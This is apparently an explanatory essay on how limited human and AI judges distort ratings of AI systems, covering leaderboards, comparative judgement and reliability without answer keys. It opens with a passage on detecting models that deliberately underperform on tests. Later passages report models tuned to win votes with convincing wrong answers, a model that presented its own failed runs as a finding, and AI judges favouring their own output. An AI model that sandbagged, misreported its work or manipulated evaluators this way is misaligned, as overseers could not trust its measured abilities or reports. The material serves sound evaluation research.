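The first test mostly missed models that were cautious on every item, because their answers looked like those of a model that really is stricter. A second test compared each model's result on 40 items with its earlier record and detected 84% of these models. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of the cases of each kind.

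An earlier record helps only if the system was not already holding back at the time. A strong system could also hide its ability by solving every item up to some level of difficulty and failing everything harder. That produces the first pattern in the example, which has an l_z of 1.2 and is more regular than most honest results. The models in the experiment were following a simple instruction, and none had been trained to imitate a weaker model's answers.

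## What a limited judge does to a rating

When a task has no answer key, a judge has to choose between two systems' answers. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev explain in *POLYRATING* (2024) that ratings fitted to those choices are the ones that best predict the judge's preferences. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes predicting preferences from measuring accuracy, which requires marking each answer against a key or a set of criteria. A judge who always chose the longer answer would produce precise and consistent ratings, but they would rank systems by how much they write.

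### A judge who sees the difference one time in ten

Suppose system A answers every prompt better than system B. On a share g of the prompts, the judge can see that A's answer is better and chooses it. On the rest, the judge sees no difference and guesses. A wins all of the first group and half of the second:

P(A wins) = g + (1 − g)/2 = 0.5 + g/2

If g is 10%, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points. With 400 votes, A's share has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so its expected margin over 50% is two standard errors and B has about a 2% chance of coming out ahead. If g is 1%, A wins 50.5% of the votes and leads by 3.5 rating points, and reaching the same confidence takes 40,000 votes.

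With enough votes, the ratings put the systems in the right order in both cases, but the rating gap is far too small. More generally, if A's answer is better on a share q of the prompts and B's is better on the rest, A wins 0.5 + g(q − 0.5) of the votes. When g is 10%, a true lead of 400 points (q = 91%) appears as 29 points, a true lead of 800 appears as 34, and no lead can appear as more than 35. Adding systems of intermediate strength helps when chess results are lopsided, but it doesn't help here because the judge is no better at comparing A or B with a third system.

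An analyst who knew g could undo the shrinkage, but the votes don't reveal g. A's 54% win rate could come from a 400-point lead and a judge who sees the difference on 10% of prompts, or from a 57-point lead and a judge who sees it on half of them.

The share g probably also falls as systems improve, because the judge can't see as many of the differences between them. Suppose each of three successive systems answers every prompt better than the one before. If the judge can see the first improvement on 50% of prompts, the second on 10% and the third on 1%, the systems' rating leads over their predecessors are 191, 35 and 3.5 points. Progress would seem to have almost stopped, even if the systems were improving as quickly as before.

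A judge who admits to seeing no difference is much more useful than one who guesses. If the judge declares a tie on the other 90% of prompts, and a tie counts as half a win, A still scores 55%. But guesses no longer add random scatter, so 36 votes measure that score as precisely as 400 votes with guessing. This only works if the judge knows when to declare a tie, and a judge who finds the faulty derivation more convincing will not declare one.

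### When the weaker system writes better

Now suppose B writes more pleasingly. A still wins the 10% of prompts on which the judge can see the better answer, but only 40% of the rest. A's share of the votes is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%, so A is rated 28 points below B despite answering every prompt better. Collecting more votes makes this wrong order more likely. A has a 21% chance of coming out ahead by luck with 101 votes, but only a 0.6% chance with 1,001.

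The less a judge can see, the smaller the bias that reverses the order:

| Prompts where the judge sees the better answer | A's lead if the judge guesses on the rest | If A wins 49% of the rest | If A wins 40% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 191 | 186 | 147 |
| 10% | 35 | 29 | −28 |
| 1% | 3.5 | −3.4 | −66 |

A judge who recognizes A's answer as better on half the prompts can never rank B first, even if they prefer B's style on all the others. If the judge recognizes it on only 10% of prompts (g = 10%), A must win more than 44.4% of the remaining prompts to rank first. When g is 1%, A must win more than 49.5% of them, so a preference for B's style too slight to notice in a few hundred votes would be enough to put B first.

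Real biases can be this large. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that answer length shifted ratings by an average of 41 points on one public leaderboard of language models.

The usual margins of error don't account for the judge's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) checked how often confidence intervals based on AI judges' verdicts contained the true value. For some combinations of judge and dataset, intervals that ignored the judge's errors never contained it. When methods used a random tenth of the data to estimate and correct those errors, the intervals contained the true value at close to the intended rate.

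An analyst can also try to remove a known bias by adding it to the statistical model, for instance by letting answer length explain part of each win. This works only if length and quality vary separately. If A's answers are always both better and longer than B's by the same amount, the votes can't show whether the judge is rewarding quality or length, and more votes of the same kind won't help. The analyst needs different comparisons, such as a short and a long version of the same answer, or some verdicts from a judge who is known to be right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) works out when a correction based on prior assumptions is justified and proposes other designs for when it is not. Among the 15 AI judges it tested, a preference for long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, so a correction that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

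### Which errors average out

Judges' errors come in three kinds, which shrink at different rates. Let n be the total number of votes and m the number of judges. The typical error in A's share of the votes is then roughly

error² = (shared bias)² + (spread of private biases)²/m + 0.25/n

The last term is the random scatter of single votes, and it shrinks with every vote. The middle term comes from tastes that differ from judge to judge, and it shrinks only when more people take part. Nothing in the formula reduces the first term. In the example above, the shared bias was 9 percentage points, since A won 46% of the votes and would have won 55% without it. If private biases have a spread of 10 points, the errors are as follows:

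| Who votes | Shared bias | Typical error in A's share |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 1,000 votes | none | 10.1 points |
| 100 judges, 10 votes each | none | 1.9 points |
| 100 judges, 10 votes each | 9 points | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 judges, 10 votes each | 9 points | 9.0 points |

Inconsistency doesn't reliably show that a judge is bad. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that a judge who reverses a verdict on two nearly equal answers is behaving as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that such reversals average out. Errors on pairs that differ widely in quality do more damage because they compress the scale, so the same number of comparisons gives a worse ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reduces noise by giving more weight to judges who discriminate well, but it assumes that judges err independently and leaves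 shared biases to future work.

### Condorcet's theorem

The best-known argument for trusting many weak judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). As the group grows, that likelihood approaches certainty.

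For the judges in this section, the question is whether A or B is the better system:

| Chance that one vote is right | 101 votes | 1,001 votes | 10,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (g = 10%) | 84% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 50.5% (g = 1%) | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| 46% (g = 10%, with the bias above) | 21% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

The theorem also implies that a larger group is more likely to be wrong when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, as the last row shows.

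Voting in secret stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are still correlated if they have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same training or the same noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that because jurors in a trial all hear the same witnesses, their votes depend on that evidence and not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. If the main witness is a convincing liar, a jury of a thousand will be misled as surely as a jury of twelve. Likewise, adding more readers won't help catch a dropped sign in a derivation if they all know too little physics to notice it.

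For example, suppose again that A's answer is always the better one. On 60% of prompts, each voter has a 70% chance of choosing it. The other 40% are misleading, perhaps because B's mistake looks like an elegant shortcut, and each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing A's answer. A single vote is therefore right 58% of the time on average. If 1,001 people vote on every prompt, the majority is right on practically all of the first group and wrong on practically all of the second, so it is right on 60% of prompts, two percentage points more than a single voter. This matches a more realistic version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the reliability of a very large group approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

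A rating has an advantage over a jury because it can pool votes on many different prompts. If each of the 1,001 people votes on a different prompt, chosen at random, each vote independently has a 58% chance of being right about which system is better. The majority then almost certainly puts A first. Misleading prompts now act as a kind of noise, so spreading votes over many prompts is better than collecting many votes on a few. But a preference for B's style affects votes on every prompt, so spreading them out does not remove this bias.

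### Why a weak judge can still be a good one

People often recognise quality they could not produce. Someone who can't play the piano can still hear that one pianist plays more fluently than another. In the model, such a listener has a large g despite having no ability at the task. But the advantage varies with the task. A reader must know almost as much physics to find the error in a long derivation as to avoid making it.

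Choosing between two pieces of work is also easier than giving each a mark. A strict examiner and a lenient one may give the same script 55 and 70, but strictness doesn't affect which of two scripts an examiner prefers. Jones and Wheadon (2015) had students assess one another's work by comparison. The assessments had acceptable reliability and validity, while an alternative based on absolute judgements did poorly on both.

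AI judges seem to benefit from making comparisons too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used the strongest language models of one half-year to judge models from the next, 16 newer models in all. Pairwise judging gave better predictions about the newer models than absolute scoring. The two methods differed in squared error by a median of 0.78, while changing the judge shifted the error by a median of only 0.30.

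### Calculus judged by people who never learned it

Education researchers have tested weak human judges directly, using a method called comparative judgement. Judges see two pieces of student work at a time and choose the better one, usually without marking criteria, and the researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model to the choices.

Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, used 168 one-page answers by first-year mathematics students. The students had 15 minutes to explain how limits, continuity and partial derivatives apply to an unusual function of two variables. Three groups then judged which answers showed better conceptual understanding: experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), the students themselves, and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. Jones and Alcock drew 1,217 judgements at random from each group, and split the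 experts and the students into two subgroups each to measure agreement among experts and among students.

The two expert groups' rankings correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The students' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77, and the novices' at 0.64. The novices, who could not have answered the question themselves, did better than the researchers had expected.

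The novices seem to have managed this by looking at presentation. In interviews, they justified their choices by presentation alone, whereas the experts also gave mathematical reasons. The file size of a scanned answer, a crude measure of its length, had a correlation of 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices'. Students who understood the mathematics apparently tended to write more and set it out better, so the novices' bias mostly favored them.

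It might not have done so if the students had been writing for the novices. Their marks depended on the experts' ranking, so they had no reason to pad an answer they knew was wrong. A developer who trains a language model on the votes of people like these novices gives the model an incentive to pad wrong answers.

The students who acted as judges were biased. In 29 comparisons, a student happened to see their own answer and chose it every time. The researchers removed these comparisons from the data. One student complained that at least half the answers they had read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that people who believed this would probably mark a correct answer down. The bias toward one's own work largely cancels out across a class because each student favors a different answer, but a misconception that half the class shares does not.

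### Where novices and experts diverge

Novices have come closest to experts when judging essays. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot paid 37 people from an online platform to compare 50 essays by learners of English. Most had no experience grading such work. After 370 comparisons, their ranking correlated at 0.90 with one linguists had produced in an earlier study. An essay's position differed between the two rankings by five places on average and 15 at most. The researchers suggest that the judges, who were native English speakers, had read enough to recognize successful writing.

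The task was also fairly easy, since the essays ranged from beginner to advanced level. Thwaites and colleagues report that in their further studies, comparisons were significantly harder when the essays were closer in quality, and crowd judges needed to make more comparisons to reach satisfactory validity. The software also paired essays based on earlier results, which tends to inflate measures of reliability.

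Other essay studies are less encouraging. In *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (2025), Crossley, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between crowd and expert ratings of 400 essays, although the experts marked on a scale while the crowd compared pairs. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* (2025), Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot asked three groups of judges to comment on their choices among 25 essays. They concluded from the comments that the groups' scales differed in validity.

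Expert and non-expert judges diverged most clearly on a task where presentation offered fewer clues. In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) asked 130 students and 45 mathematicians to explain in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. They typeset all the answers identically, so judges could not rely on handwriting or layout, and the word limit left little room for differences in length. Twenty-nine mathematicians then made 1,941 comparisons, and ten people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 made 1,740. When the researchers split each group in half at random, agreement between the halves was typically 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the others. The correlation between the two groups' rankings was 0.54.

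These results show both effects of a limited judge. The non-experts' scale was narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.93 compared with the mathematicians' 1.48. Part of each spread is random error, which can be subtracted using the reliability formula in Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. This leaves a spread of about 234 chess rating points for the mathematicians and 131 for the non-experts, so the non-experts placed the same 175 answers little more than half as far apart as the mathematicians did.

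The ten people's ranking also differed from the mathematicians', and random scatter in the votes only partly explains this. Scatter lowers any correlation, and the standard correction is to divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This raises the 0.54 to between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the measure of reliability. Even with unlimited votes, people like these ten would not have reproduced the mathematicians' ranking.

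How well a judge's ranking matches an expert's also depends on how much the work varies in quality. Suppose Jones and Alcock's novices had compared only scripts whose quality, in the experts' eyes, varied a quarter as much as in the whole class. With the same pattern and scatter in their choices, their correlation with the experts would have dropped from 0.64 to about 0.20. The systems at the top of a rating list are usually also much closer in quality than the field as a whole.

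## How people and AI judges rank current AI systems

The largest ranking of AI systems by human judges comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Contrary Research, researchers at UC Berkeley launched it as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and had over 3.5 million votes by September 2025. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

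Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports ratings in chess units. It can also adjust for style, by adding terms for features such as length and formatting:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

The computer estimates β and the models' strengths together. Suppose A usually writes longer answers than B and wins 60% of the votes between them, which is a lead of 70 points. If votes on other pairs of models show that this much extra length adds 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 40 points.

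Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more terms of this kind. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, which brought in longer and harder prompts. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes.

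### Thirty-four points from first to fifteenth

On the November list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. Gemini's 34-point lead means it should win about 55% of votes against Muse Spark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company.

AI systems rank in a different order on benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published five days earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. No OpenAI model was among Arena's top 15. GPT-6.2 Astra was very new, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had joined Arena's text list in September and scored about 57 on the index.

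Both rankings could be right, because Arena's text list covers "everyday chat" while the index gives weight to physics, scientific research and factual knowledge. People also sometimes prefer OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis has human graders compare interactive 3D scenes built by models, where a failure is easier to notice than a false statement in fluent prose. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 there by 1318 to 1271, which corresponds to about 57% of the votes between them.

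The order of OpenAI's models on Arena is harder to explain by ability. A version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 is in 101st place, ahead of two newer models running at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 (108th) and GPT-5 (113th). Voters may like the older model's manner, or everyday prompts may be too easy to show what the newer ones can do. If the prompts are the limit, harder ones should make the differences visible again.

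### Harder prompts from expert users

In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking, using style-adjusted scores from 1 December 2025 for 139 models rated above 1300.

The two rankings differed most clearly on a pair of models that ordinary voters had rated almost level:

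| Model | General rating | Expert rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Opus 4.5 would win 49% of general votes against Grok 4.1 and 65% of expert votes. If general voters differed from experts only in guessing more often, Opus's lead would have shrunk but not reversed, as in the earlier model of a limited judge. Its small deficit therefore suggests that something else in Grok's answers appealed to general voters, or that Opus was better only on hard prompts. The comparison can't separate these explanations because Arena Expert has both different prompts and different voters. To separate them, experts would have to vote on everyday prompts too.

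Harder prompts also favoured "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their median gain was 15 points, compared with a median loss of 9 for the others. GPT-4o lost between 29 and 39 points, which fits the suspicion that everyday voters overrate it. But the non-thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained more (85 points) than the thinking version (about 52). This would be surprising if experts voted only on correctness. They may also value brevity or clarity, and some of the difference may be chance.

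### Checking the claims one by one

Expert voters still give opinions, and few check every fact. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. It explained that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because manual fact-checking is "slow and labor-intensive".

The method has four steps:

1. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and splits each answer into single claims.
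2. It keeps the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would check the age of the US president, for example, but not whether the president is doing a good job.
3. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that it has already verified.
4. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.

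An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall, and beats one whose claims are false overall. Arena then looks for the single set of ratings that best fits the votes and the factual results together. In simplified form, it minimises

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factual results)

The default weight, w, is 25%. At 100%, a model could do well by making very few claims. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes a single true claim. The first averages about 0.9 and the second about 1, so the second ranks higher, though most readers would prefer the first. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same point and calls the checking "very pedantic".

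By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims. In text chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five on average. If errors were independent, only half of five-claim answers would be completely true (0.87⁵ = 0.50). With web search, 89% of claims were true, but answers contained nearly ten. On the same assumption, fewer than a third of ten-claim answers would be completely true. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share of flawless answers should be higher.

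As the factual weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gain or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. Most of the voters' favorite models lose points. Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the two scores and called the signals "largely orthogonal".

This is good evidence that votes alone don't measure factual accuracy. The new ranking has a different limit, since it defines truth by credible sources on the internet. There may be no web page that contradicts a dropped sign in a new derivation, or any that supports a correct but unpublished result. The ranking also averages over claims, so a fatal mistake counts no more than a wrong date.

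### Models tuned to please voters

A developer who wants a high rank on a vote-based leaderboard can train its model to win votes. In the best-known case, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and it reached second place. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, added the publicly downloadable version and changed their rules for developers. The public version entered in 32nd place. It is now 260th of 427, though most of the later drop is due to newer models.

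The case shows how much tuning can change a rating, but not whether it made the answers worse. Experiments with known right answers can show that. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and others reported that training a model on human approval raised the share of its wrong answers that people accepted as right by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, without making the model better at either.

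Arena's own data show a milder form of this. Voters' ratings have risen over time for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's models have also steadily improved in factual accuracy. The factual accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the year before July 2026, and the most accurate Gemini models were still the 2.5 series. The developers may have improved other things that voters rightly value, so this doesn't show that voters were deceived.

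Arena defends preference as a target in its own right. It writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since a chat assistant has to communicate well. Votes also show whether an answer addressed what the person wanted, which fact-checking can't determine, and they come from people judging answers to their own prompts. This argument is strong for much everyday use. Someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email is the best judge of whether it sounds friendly. The argument is weaker for legal questions, where the asker usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Arena also found models least factual on legal and government questions.

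Arena also ranks models by what happens during longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files a model produces, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. Such signals need careful design too. One originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model had more chances to score the more mistakes it made, and earned nothing if it got everything right the first time. Arena changed the rule in September.

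### Professionals comparing AI work with human work

If ordinary voters miss too much, one remedy is to have professionals judge work in their own field. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

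In the first results, on 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives its win rate by type of file:

| Type of file | Claude Opus 4.1's win rate |
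|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint | 48% |

GPT-5 did better on plain text, with 22%. The tasks differ between file types, so layout may not be the cause. But professionals can be impressed by layout too, and the leading model fell behind on the files that had little of it.

Scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported a result of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*, and OpenAI's updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. These figures count a tie as a full success, so 50% falls slightly short of equality. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model at 50% has won 40% and lost 50%. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in 2026, according to EconoTimes (2026).

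A win rate against people becomes less informative once the models usually win, for the same reason as in lopsided chess matches. With 220 tasks and no ties, the results would be:

| Comparisons the model wins | Its lead over the professionals | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 156 points | 26 |
| 90% | 382 points | 39 |
| 95% | 512 points | 54 |
| 99% | 798 points | 118 |

The graders' mistakes also limit the score. If they pick the worse piece of work 10% of the time, a model that always does better work than the professionals still wins only 90% of comparisons, so its lead stays at 382 points however much it improves.

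*GDPval* describes its win rate as having no upper limit, because stronger models can replace the human professionals as the standard of comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) already compares models with one another on these tasks. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was first with 1777 points, plus or minus about 33. Comparing models with one another keeps the contests close, but it doesn't help a grader who can't tell which of two excellent legal briefs contains the subtle error. Unless some human work stays in the rating pool, the ratings also no longer show how far the models are ahead of people.

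Epoch AI instead grades AI work against a fixed standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work and graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The graders' knowledge of the job mattered. GPT-6 Astra ran one experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reader who had never run such an experiment might have found the report convincing.

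In Hong's November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are nearly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so graders who know the work well can still separate top systems with nearly equal benchmark scores. They can do this only while the models fall short of the standard. Epoch AI has already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

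### Physicians and AI judges on the same answers

Expert graders are expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool, and collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. Each of the three general models then judged the same pairs.

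The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on all five criteria. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21.1 points for GPT-5.5.

The AI judges generally agreed about the best system, but not about the rest. The table gives each judge's Kendall's τ with the physicians, averaged over the five criteria, and what it means for the six pairs that four systems form:

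| Judge | Average τ | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |
| All three together | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |

A random order would get three of the six pairs right on average, so GPT-5.5 did worse than chance. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The three judges combined did worse than two of them did alone. The AI judges reported larger differences between the systems than the physicians did.

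The physicians are a better reference than the AI judges, but not a perfect one. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers on the five-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other about 75% of the time, compared with 52% if both had chosen at random. Length may have influenced the physicians too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did well on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may be better, or they may only look more thorough. If they only look more thorough, GPT-5.5's favorable ratings of its own short answers were partly justified.

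OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. An independent statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also came first on questions from another benchmark, by a smaller margin. But Feng and colleagues mention a different study, with 12 physicians and questions from ChatGPT users, where general models beat specialised tools, so the ranking may depend on whose questions the judges see.

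### Fitting AI judges to human votes

Researchers can use thousands of human votes to measure an AI judge's errors and correct for them. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight AI judges each decide about 25,000 comparisons from Arena's data, then computed ratings for 55 models. The judges' rankings matched the human ranking well, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. The judges agreed with voters much less on single comparisons, picking the same winner only 72% to 78% of the time even when both picked one, but most of these disagreements averaged out in the rankings.

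The distances between models were less accurate. The AI judges' ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge. Every judge rated weak models too low and strong ones too high. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to the rating calculation. Their judges score each answer out of ten, but the calculation counts a 9 to 8 win the same as an 8 to 2 win.

They therefore replaced each win with a probability. If s is the difference in marks, the better answer counts as

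1/(1 + e^(−βs))

of a win, and the researchers choose β so that the probabilities fit human votes. If β were 0.5, a difference of 6 marks would count as 95% of a win and a difference of 1 as 62%. The correction reduced the average error to 17.9 points for models left out of the fitting. That is useful to a developer who wants to predict a place on Arena, though it is still half the distance between first and fifteenth.

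But this method can't show whether the AI judge or the voters are right. Kargi and Salinas state that they estimate a model's rating on the human leaderboard, not its underlying skill. Suppose an AI judge detects false claims that most voters miss, and so rates two models 100 points apart when voters rate them 40 apart. Calibration removes the extra 60 points as error. The better the judge is than the voters, the more correct information this can discard.

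As systems improve, an AI judge can also lose the ability to tell them apart before people do. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 77 teams' systems made teaching videos for particular kinds of pupil. An AI judge marked all the videos on 22 points and picked ten systems for a vote by 59 people. It clearly identified the weakest systems but gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, and its order for them didn't match the voters'. The voters' order was also uncertain, because they made only 246 comparisons, or about 49 per system. That gives a standard error of roughly 50 rating points for a system facing equally strong opponents.

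### Preferring one's own work

GPT-5.5's verdicts on its own medical answers are an example of self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right if it also writes the best ones. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier findings of self-preference may partly reflect real differences in quality, though the bias seems to be larger than those differences explain. Bias and better answers are hard to tell apart on Arena's prompts because nobody knows for certain which answer is better.

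Epoch AI's staff could judge the output for their own tasks because they knew what good work looked like. Hong found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. A ranking that used these models as judges would have put them above the people who had outperformed them. The staff could detect this error only because they were still better at the work than the models.

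## Estimating reliability from agreement, without an answer key

Agreement between judges gives some information about how reliable they are, even when none of them knows the right answers. If two people separately work out a long sum and both get 48,317, they are probably right, because there are many possible wrong answers and two people who made mistakes would be unlikely to get the same one. An analyst who sees only how often judges agree can therefore put limits on how often they are right, but only by assuming something about their errors.

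### Certifying a model as better than people

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to test whether a program that sorts items into categories is more accurate than the people who labelled its test data. The usual score can't show this, because it counts every disagreement with the human labels as the program's mistake. The paper's method compares the highest accuracy the average labeller could have with the lowest the program could have.

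Suppose two people give the same answer to 72% of the questions. Whenever both are right they agree, so both are right on at most 72%. Assume also that each person is at least as likely to be right when the other is right as in general, which normally holds because some questions are easier for everybody. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies:

accuracy of the first × accuracy of the second ≤ chance that both are right ≤ 72%

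If the two are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most √0.72, or 85%. For a larger group, the same limit applies to average accuracy, with agreement averaged over all pairs.

Comparing the program's answers with a pooled label, such as the majority vote, gives a minimum for its accuracy. This assumes that where the pooled label is wrong, the program gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the error. The program agrees with the label when both are right or when it repeats the label's error. It is accurate when both are right or when it alone is right. Under the assumption, it is right alone at least as often as it repeats an error, so its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate. A program that agrees with the pooled label on 88% of questions is therefore right on at least 88%, three points above the limit for the average person.

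This margin is smaller than it looks. If annotators differ in accuracy, a strict version of the limit also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. That raises the limit from 84.9% to 86.5% with ten annotators and to 88.1% with five, so 88% agreement would fall just short with five. Comparing 88% with 85% also takes about 4,600 questions to reach 95% confidence, by the formula of Xu and colleagues. The certificate covers only the average annotator, so the best annotator or the pooled label could still be more accurate than the program.

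The researchers checked both assumptions on pictures with known answers, in which ten annotators had to name the most common colour or shape. The annotators averaged 84% on colours and 54% on shapes, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results on three language tasks:

| Task | Limit for the average person | Strict limit | Best program's agreement | Confidence that it is better |
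|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| How positive is a sentence, in five grades? | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | not certified |

Confidence is low in the first row because that test had only 1,821 sentences, compared with 10,000 in the second.

Errors that the annotators share do not invalidate the human limit, because they raise agreement and therefore the limit, which makes a certificate harder to get. Specialisation, however, can make the limit too low. If two annotators are each right only in their own half of the subject, they might never agree, and the limit would be zero even though each is right half the time. The assumption about the program is more worrying, because such programs learn from labels written by similar people and may also learn their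 mistakes.

### Three judges and no answer key

With at least three judges and a stronger assumption, an analyst can estimate each judge's accuracy instead of only limiting it. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases where several doctors assess each patient and nobody knows the patient's true condition. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as the provisional truth.
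2. Count how often each judge departs from it, and in which direction.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

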